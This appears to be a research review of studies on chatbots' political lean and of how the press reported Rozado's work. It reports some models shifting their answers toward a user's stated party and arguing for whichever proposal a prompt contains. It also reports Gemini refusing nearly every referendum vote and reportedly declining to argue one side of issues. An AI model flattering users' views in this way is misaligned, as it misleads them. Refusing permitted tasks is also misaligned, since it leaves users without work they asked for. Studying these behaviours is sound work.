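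By their main measure, the models moved eight times as far toward the Republican asker as toward the Democratic one. Much of this asymmetry may arise because the models had less room to move left. A model that starts at 73.5%, the middle of the default range, can rise by 26.5 points but fall by 73.5. The observed rises of 10 to 17 points would use 38% to 64% of the room above that starting point, and the observed falls would use 38% to 84% of the room below it.

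Törnberg and Schimmel also tried presenting the user as an "ordinary American", a student doing homework or a retiree filling in a survey. These descriptions changed the answers by at most 0.035 on a measure that moved by 0.47 when a sentence said the user was conservative. So a user who doesn't mention politics would probably still get left-leaning answers to such questions. Rozado's scores describe that situation, but they are a poor guide to what a chatbot tells someone who says they are conservative.

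Few users start by stating their party, but a chatbot may pick up hints from earlier conversations. Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project tested this in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Just before the November midterms, 160 American ChatGPT users asked the same election questions in their own accounts with memory on and off. Memory moved the answers toward the user's party by only 0.10 standard deviations. These preliminary results suggest that chatbots adapt to users much less in ordinary use than they can when users state their political identity.

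### A test's zero is not the average voter

Rozado compared the chatbots' scores with the neutral point of each test. On the Political Compass, that is the point where left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out under the designers' scoring. Random answers also land near it, as Rozado found, and they contain no information about what voters think. Measuring a lean relative to voters would take a different calculation:

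lean relative to voters = chatbot's score − voters' average score on the same test

Rozado's study has no voter scores, so we can't use it to tell how far a chatbot is from the average voter. A chatbot at −3.69 on the economic axis would be 1.69 points to the left of voters if they averaged −2, and 4.69 points to their left if they averaged 1.

The tests also place the political center at different points. In *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* (2023), Fujimoto and Takemoto found that ChatGPT was 2.8% to the right on the Political Coordinates Test, 16.9% to the left on the Political Spectrum Quiz and 30% to the left on the Political Compass. A different center may also explain the centrist results on the Nolan Test. Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass exaggerates some models' lean.

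The Political Compass can also push scores to the right. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones among the test's 62. On their scale from −2 to 2, where "agree" is worth one point, someone who answered "agree" to every statement would score (36 − 20) ÷ 62 = 0.26, slightly right of center. If chatbots tend to agree, their left-wing scores understate how far left they lean.

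Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, avoided the problem by comparing chatbots with Swiss politicians and parties. He gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. Because voters elected these politicians, their average position is a better stand-in for the electorate than the zero point on a test's scale, though politicians are not average voters.

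The models stood moderately to the left of parliament's average. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. On a map of all the answers, however, their average position was closest to two parties in the middle, the Green Liberals and The Centre.

Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini refused nearly every time, which left eight. For each model, he calculated the correlation between a party's position from left to right and the model's agreement with it. The correlation averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire but 0.34 on the referendums, where most models agreed most with The Centre and the center-right FDP. They agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with The Centre on the questionnaire,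 but 22 points less on the referendums.

His main explanation is that models reject more proposals when the tradeoffs are concrete, while left-wing parties more often recommend change. Grok voted yes on only three of 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Counting such votes as centrist mistakes caution for ideology.

The models may also have remembered the referendum results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote in 47 of 48. Barmettler argues that memory would not determine which party a model agrees with, but it would move models toward The Centre if that party's recommendations match the results more often than the Social Democrats' do, which seems likely for a party in the middle. He found no significant drop in matches for referendums held after a model's release, but there were few such referendums. The study is better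 evidence that questionnaire scores predict concrete choices poorly than that chatbots are centrist.

### What chatbots write freely

In his 2025 report, Rozado followed his own recommendation and studied open-ended writing, along with three of the old tests. He measured 20 chatbots in four ways:

- He compared their wording with 2,000 two-word phrases from the US Congress, half of them typical of Democrats ("gun violence") and half of Republicans ("balanced budget").
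- He had another model, GPT-4o mini, label their policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. There were 30 recommendations on each of 27 topics, or 810 per chatbot.
- He had GPT-4o mini rate how positively they wrote about 290 public figures, with 15 texts on each.
- He gave them three political orientation tests, ten times each.

All 20 chatbots used wording closer to that of Democrats and wrote mainly left-leaning recommendations. They also tended to write more positively about left-of-center figures and scored left of center on the tests on average. This answers much of the objection about forced choice, because only the tests made the chatbots pick from a list of responses.

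It is still unclear where zero, the political center, should lie. GPT-4o mini's output determined what counted as centrist, and Rozado points out that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday language. The phrase count has some outside support, because when he applied it to a million news articles from 48 outlets, the results correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias.

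Rozado combined the four measures into a ranking by converting each score to its distance from the average model, in standard deviations. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B was the least biased, followed by Grok, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most biased. He describes even the least biased models as moderately left-leaning, and notes that other methods might rank the models differently.

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested whether newer chatbots gave one side or both on controversial political questions. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning side in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Even Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, gave only the left-leaning side half the time. Like Rozado's 2024 study, the test found an overall lean to the left, but Gemini's answers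 show that a leading chatbot can discuss these questions without taking a side.

A Swedish study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), reached a different result. It gave six models writing tasks in Swedish before the September 2026 election. The study combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks, such as essays and social media posts, in neutral, favorable and unfavorable versions. Each model received 24,717 prompts, for a total of 148,302 responses. Another model judged which side each text took, and humans had not finished checking those judgments at publication.

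The Social Democrats, who lead Sweden's left bloc, were numerically the closest party to all six models, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. In October, Chalmers University of Technology announced the results under the headline *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). That goes further than the evidence, because the measure makes party preferences hard to detect:

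distance = average of |model's position − party's position|

Parties have positions of −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from each party would depend only on how strong the party's positions were, not which side it took. The party with the mildest positions would come out closest.

The models also tended to argue for whatever proposal the prompt contained. On a scale from −2 to 2, the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favor of a third legal gender and 0.79 in favor of repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed. A model that supports both ends up in the political middle, but that doesn't make it moderate. Bruinsma and colleagues add that all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans in a similar American test.

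The table compares one-sidedness in the two 2026 tests for the five companies that appear in both.

| Company | Answers giving only the left-leaning side (Washington Post) | Proposals on which most texts were balanced, out of 107 (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 77 (GPT Chat Latest) |
| DeepSeek | 70% (V4 Pro) | 11 (V4 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 31 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
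| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 9 (Grok 4.3) |
| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

OpenAI's chatbot was the most one-sided in the American test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. The tests differed in language, task and some of the model versions, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but neither result shows how OpenAI's chatbots handle politics in general.

The two tests agree more closely on Grok's answers about gender. Grok gave only the right-leaning side on trans rights in the Washington Post's test, and in the Swedish test it opposed a third legal gender (−0.46), which the other five models supported. It also favored requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants (1.22), on which the others averaged close to zero. A single left-right score would hide this pattern, since Grok still gave only the left-leaning side in 40% of its answers in the Washington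 Post's test.

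## How the study was reported and cited

The New York Times brought Rozado's results to a general audience while his paper was still a preprint, a month after Röttger and colleagues criticized the use of the Political Compass on chatbots. Ashkenas explained in *When your chatbot starts getting too political* (2024) that the newspaper's opinion section had asked Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, to reflect on the paper. Chatbots' politics had just become news because Google had apologized in February for a version of Gemini that avoided drawing white people even when users asked for historical Nazi soldiers.

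Mowshowitz's essay *How A.I. Chatbots Become Political* came out on 27 March 2024. The New York Times also ran it as *Quiz* (2024), which let readers compare their politics with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Mowshowitz wrote that "almost all" of the models favored left-wing views and that none was extreme, which is a fair summary. He put the total cost of training LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT at about $2,000. He also called for laws requiring visibility into how developers train the most advanced models.

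In one place he went further than the study, writing that the leanings show up in how models frame their answers and in which information they share or leave out. Rozado had recorded only which of the allowed answers each chatbot picked, so his data couldn't show this. Some evidence about framing came a year later, in his 2025 report on free writing.

### From the press release to the news

PLOS, the publisher of *PLOS ONE*, issued a press release on 31 July 2024, which Scimex published in full in *Who would AI vote for?*. PLOS wrote that "a significant majority" of the chatbots gave left-of-center responses, that the base models' answers were mostly incoherent, and that the results were not evidence of deliberate bias. But PLOS also referred to the left-leaning responses of "all LLMs analyzed here", while the corresponding passage in Rozado's paper does not include the word "all". Reporters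 who wrote that every chatbot leaned left could have taken that claim from the release.

The release also names the study's funder, the Institute for Cultural Evolution. A book by the institute's president, Steve McIntosh, was part of the training text for DepolarizingGPT. McIntosh also helped discuss the data for all three fine-tuned models but, according to the funding statement, had no other role. The connection is relevant to the fine-tuning experiment, where the funder's ideas defined what counted as "depolarizing", but it has no obvious bearing on the scores of the 24 chatbots.

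Business Standard published a story from the Press Trust of India, a news agency, under the headline *Most chatbots inherently left-leaning but with ability to learn bias*. The story stayed close to PLOS's press release and included Rozado's clarification that his results are not evidence that companies "deliberately instilled" political preferences. That phrase comes from the release, though his paper has a similar caveat. "Inherently" in the headline is harder to defend, since Rozado couldn't tell whether the lean came from pretraining or was added later.

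The table compares six accounts on three points that were easy to get wrong.

| Account | Which chatbots leaned left | Base models | Was the lean deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, March 2024 | "almost all" | close to the center | raised as a question; attempts at steering seemed to have failed |
| PLOS release on Scimex, July 2024 | "most", but "all" in one sentence | neutral but mostly incoherent | no evidence of it |
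| Business Standard, August 2024 | "most" | not mentioned | no evidence of it |
| Pomeroy (2024), in *Why Does Every Leading Large Language Model Lean Left Politically?*, August 2024 | all ("invariably") | not mentioned | quotes Rozado's statement that the results don't show it |
| ScienceAlert, undated | the average across all models | no bias found, but answers hard to interpret | no suggestion of it |
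| Hedrih (2024), in *Large language models tend to express left-of-center political viewpoints*, September 2024 | "many", but not all | neutral or incoherent | not discussed |

### "Most" or "every"

Ross Pomeroy, the editor of RealClearScience, wrote that the 24 chatbots "invariably lean slightly left". The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, republished his article, and RealClearWire ran the same text under a blunter headline, *Every Leading Large Language Model Leans Left Politically* (2024). Liberty Nation also reported, in *Who's to Blame for Widespread Political Bias in AI*, that "each one" of the chatbots slanted left.

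In Mind Matters' *Are Chatbots Biased?* (2024), Richard Stevens, a lawyer and a fellow of the Discovery Institute's center on natural and artificial intelligence, used the preprint to count where the 24 chatbots fell on five of the tests. He thought Rozado's phrase "tend to" was too tepid. The last column below checks his counts using the means and standard deviations in the published paper, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

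| Test | Left of center, by Stevens's count | Not left of center | Expected number not left of center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | 24 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | 24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Political Coordinates | 22 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Eysenck | 23 | 1 | 1.3 |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz | 20 | 4 (all "libertarian") | 3.5 |

On the Political Coordinates Test, for example, the average chatbot is 1.07 standard deviations to the left of zero (11.43 ÷ 10.68). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 14% of the 24 chatbots, or 3.4, would be to the right of zero. Stevens counted two, and his other figures are just as close to the values expected from the published averages.

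On these five tests, 113 of 120 placements were on the left, so "most" is if anything an understatement. But Stevens left out the Nolan Test, which classified most of the chatbots as centrists, and the Political Typology Quiz, which classified one of Meta's models as "Ambivalent Right". "Invariably" is correct for the Political Compass and the Political Spectrum Quiz, but not for all eleven tests together. Every chatbot might still land on the left if we averaged its results across all the tests, but Rozado didn't calculate such an average in the paper.

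Stevens also objected to the questions, which he called "vague, ambiguous, and loaded". One of his examples is the Political Compass statement that globalization should primarily serve humanity rather than trans-national corporations. Few people would side with the corporations when the choice is worded that way, so if agreement earns points on the left, nearly everyone gets them. This objection is reasonable, but it undercuts his other point, because the more loaded the questions are, the less we can learn about the chatbots from the figure of 113 out of 120.

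A similar figure, 23 of 24, comes from *The Politics of AI*, Rozado's report for the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank, published in October 2024. The report also examined 24 models and concentrated on British and European politics. Rozado found left-leaning answers in almost every category of question from all the models except one, which its makers had designed to be right of center. The two studies are easy to confuse because they have the same author, year and number of models.

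### What happened to the base-model caveat

Rozado's first preprint called its results on base models "preliminary evidence." Mowshowitz dropped that uncertainty before the paper was published, writing that most models land near the center after their initial training because the text they learn from comes from across the political spectrum. Rozado hadn't given that explanation, and the apparent neutrality had surprised him.

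The blogger Kevin Drum then summarized the essay in a Jabberwocking post, *Commercial chatbots lean to the left*. He described the base models as "untrained" and "pretty centrist". The models had been pretrained, so "untrained" is wrong, and his post gives no indication that many of their replies were unusable.

Drum also guessed at the cause. He thought Silicon Valley and the general slant of written culture both played a part, along with training against racist, sexist and hateful answers, which in his view pushes models away from the modern right. Rozado's data don't test these guesses. Hagendorff made a longer version of the argument about training in 2025.

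The accounts written after publication did better, probably because the paper and the press release were both more cautious by then. ScienceAlert reported no sign of bias in the base models but added that their responses were difficult to collate meaningfully. It also mistakenly gave GPT-3.5 as an example of a base model. GPT-3.5 was among the 24 chatbots, and the base models came from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Hedrih, writing for the psychology news site PsyPost, reported that the base models struggled with the questions and often gave neutral or incoherent replies. He inferred that fine-tuning probably enables models to answer political questions coherently, which is a safer conclusion than that it makes them left-wing.

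The fine-tuning experiment was also overstated. Stevens wrote that Rozado had shown that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could change a chatbot's viewpoints. Rozado used only supervised fine-tuning on his three models, so his results are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Intent, and bias "against conservatives"

In his article, which ran in The Daily Signal, Pomeroy overstated how uniform the models' leftward lean was but was careful about its cause. He asked whether developers might be tuning their models to the left or whether the training data might be biased, and wrote that Rozado could not settle the question. He also quoted the full passage in which Rozado says his results aren't evidence of deliberate bias.

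Mowshowitz, working from the preprint, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He asked whether the people who fine-tune models were "pushing their own agendas", and noted that any such effort seemed to be going badly, given the results for Meta's models and Grok. He thought it more likely that companies train for answers they expect to be inoffensive, and that a mild left-libertarian outlook feels "normal" to them. The scattered results count against tight political control by the companies, but they don't rule out a looser preference, which would also produce a lean of uneven strength.

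Other outlets were less careful. In *Study confirms AI is "left-leaning," more biased against conservatives* (2024), the Houston talk radio station KTRH quoted Raven Harrison, a political strategist, who said that a "radical left-leaning firm" had created ChatGPT. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why chatbots from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba also leaned left, unless ChatGPT's lean spread to all of them, which Rozado doubted.

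AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024) reprints the opening of an article that also has the words "biased against conservatives" in its headline. AllSides rates the political slant of news outlets, and Rozado had used its ratings to choose the magazines for his fine-tuned models. The article, from an outlet AllSides rates "Lean Right", calls the study the first of its kind, although Rozado had published a smaller one on ChatGPT the year before.

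The bigger problem is that Rozado didn't measure bias against conservatives. A chatbot that picks left-wing answers on a questionnaire might still summarize a conservative argument fairly, or help a conservative user as readily as a progressive one. To test this, a researcher would have to give the chatbot matching tasks for the two sides and compare the results. Mowshowitz made a claim of this kind about Gemini, saying it often refused to argue for one side of an issue but would argue for the other. He didn't attribute that to Rozado's tests.

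### How researchers have used it

Hagendorff relies on the study's weakest result, the one about base models, when he attributes the political lean of LLMs to post-training. Brookings borrowed Rozado's wording for its own tests of newer chatbots. This is a safer use of the study because it doesn't depend on whether the old scores still hold or on what caused them.

Rozado followed up on the study in a newsletter update, *New results of state of the art LLMs*. He noted that his detailed analysis was over a year old and gave newer models four popular political orientation tests. The models still leaned left, though Grok-3 appeared closer to the center. In the abstract of his March 2025 report, he described studies based on such tests as limited and gave this as his reason for adding other methods.

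The Washington Post took a different approach when it tested chatbots in June 2026. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) based its test on research from Dartmouth and Stanford, for which researchers had written more than two dozen questions that people might plausibly ask a chatbot. The models answered in their own words, and a reporter judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check for consistency, the Post asked each question five times and had an OpenAI model sort the replies, which agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases.

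This avoids the forced choice in Rozado's questionnaires, but the Post limited answers to 30 words, fewer than the original researchers had allowed. Anthropic replied that Claude normally has more room for context when it discusses politics. The limit probably made some chatbots look more one-sided than they are in ordinary use. It can't fully explain the one-sided answers, though, because Gemini included both sides in more than 90% of its answers under the same limit.

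Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford asked a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether chatbots' answers seemed slanted. These ratings show how the answers look to the public, which Rozado's scores cannot show. People preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views.
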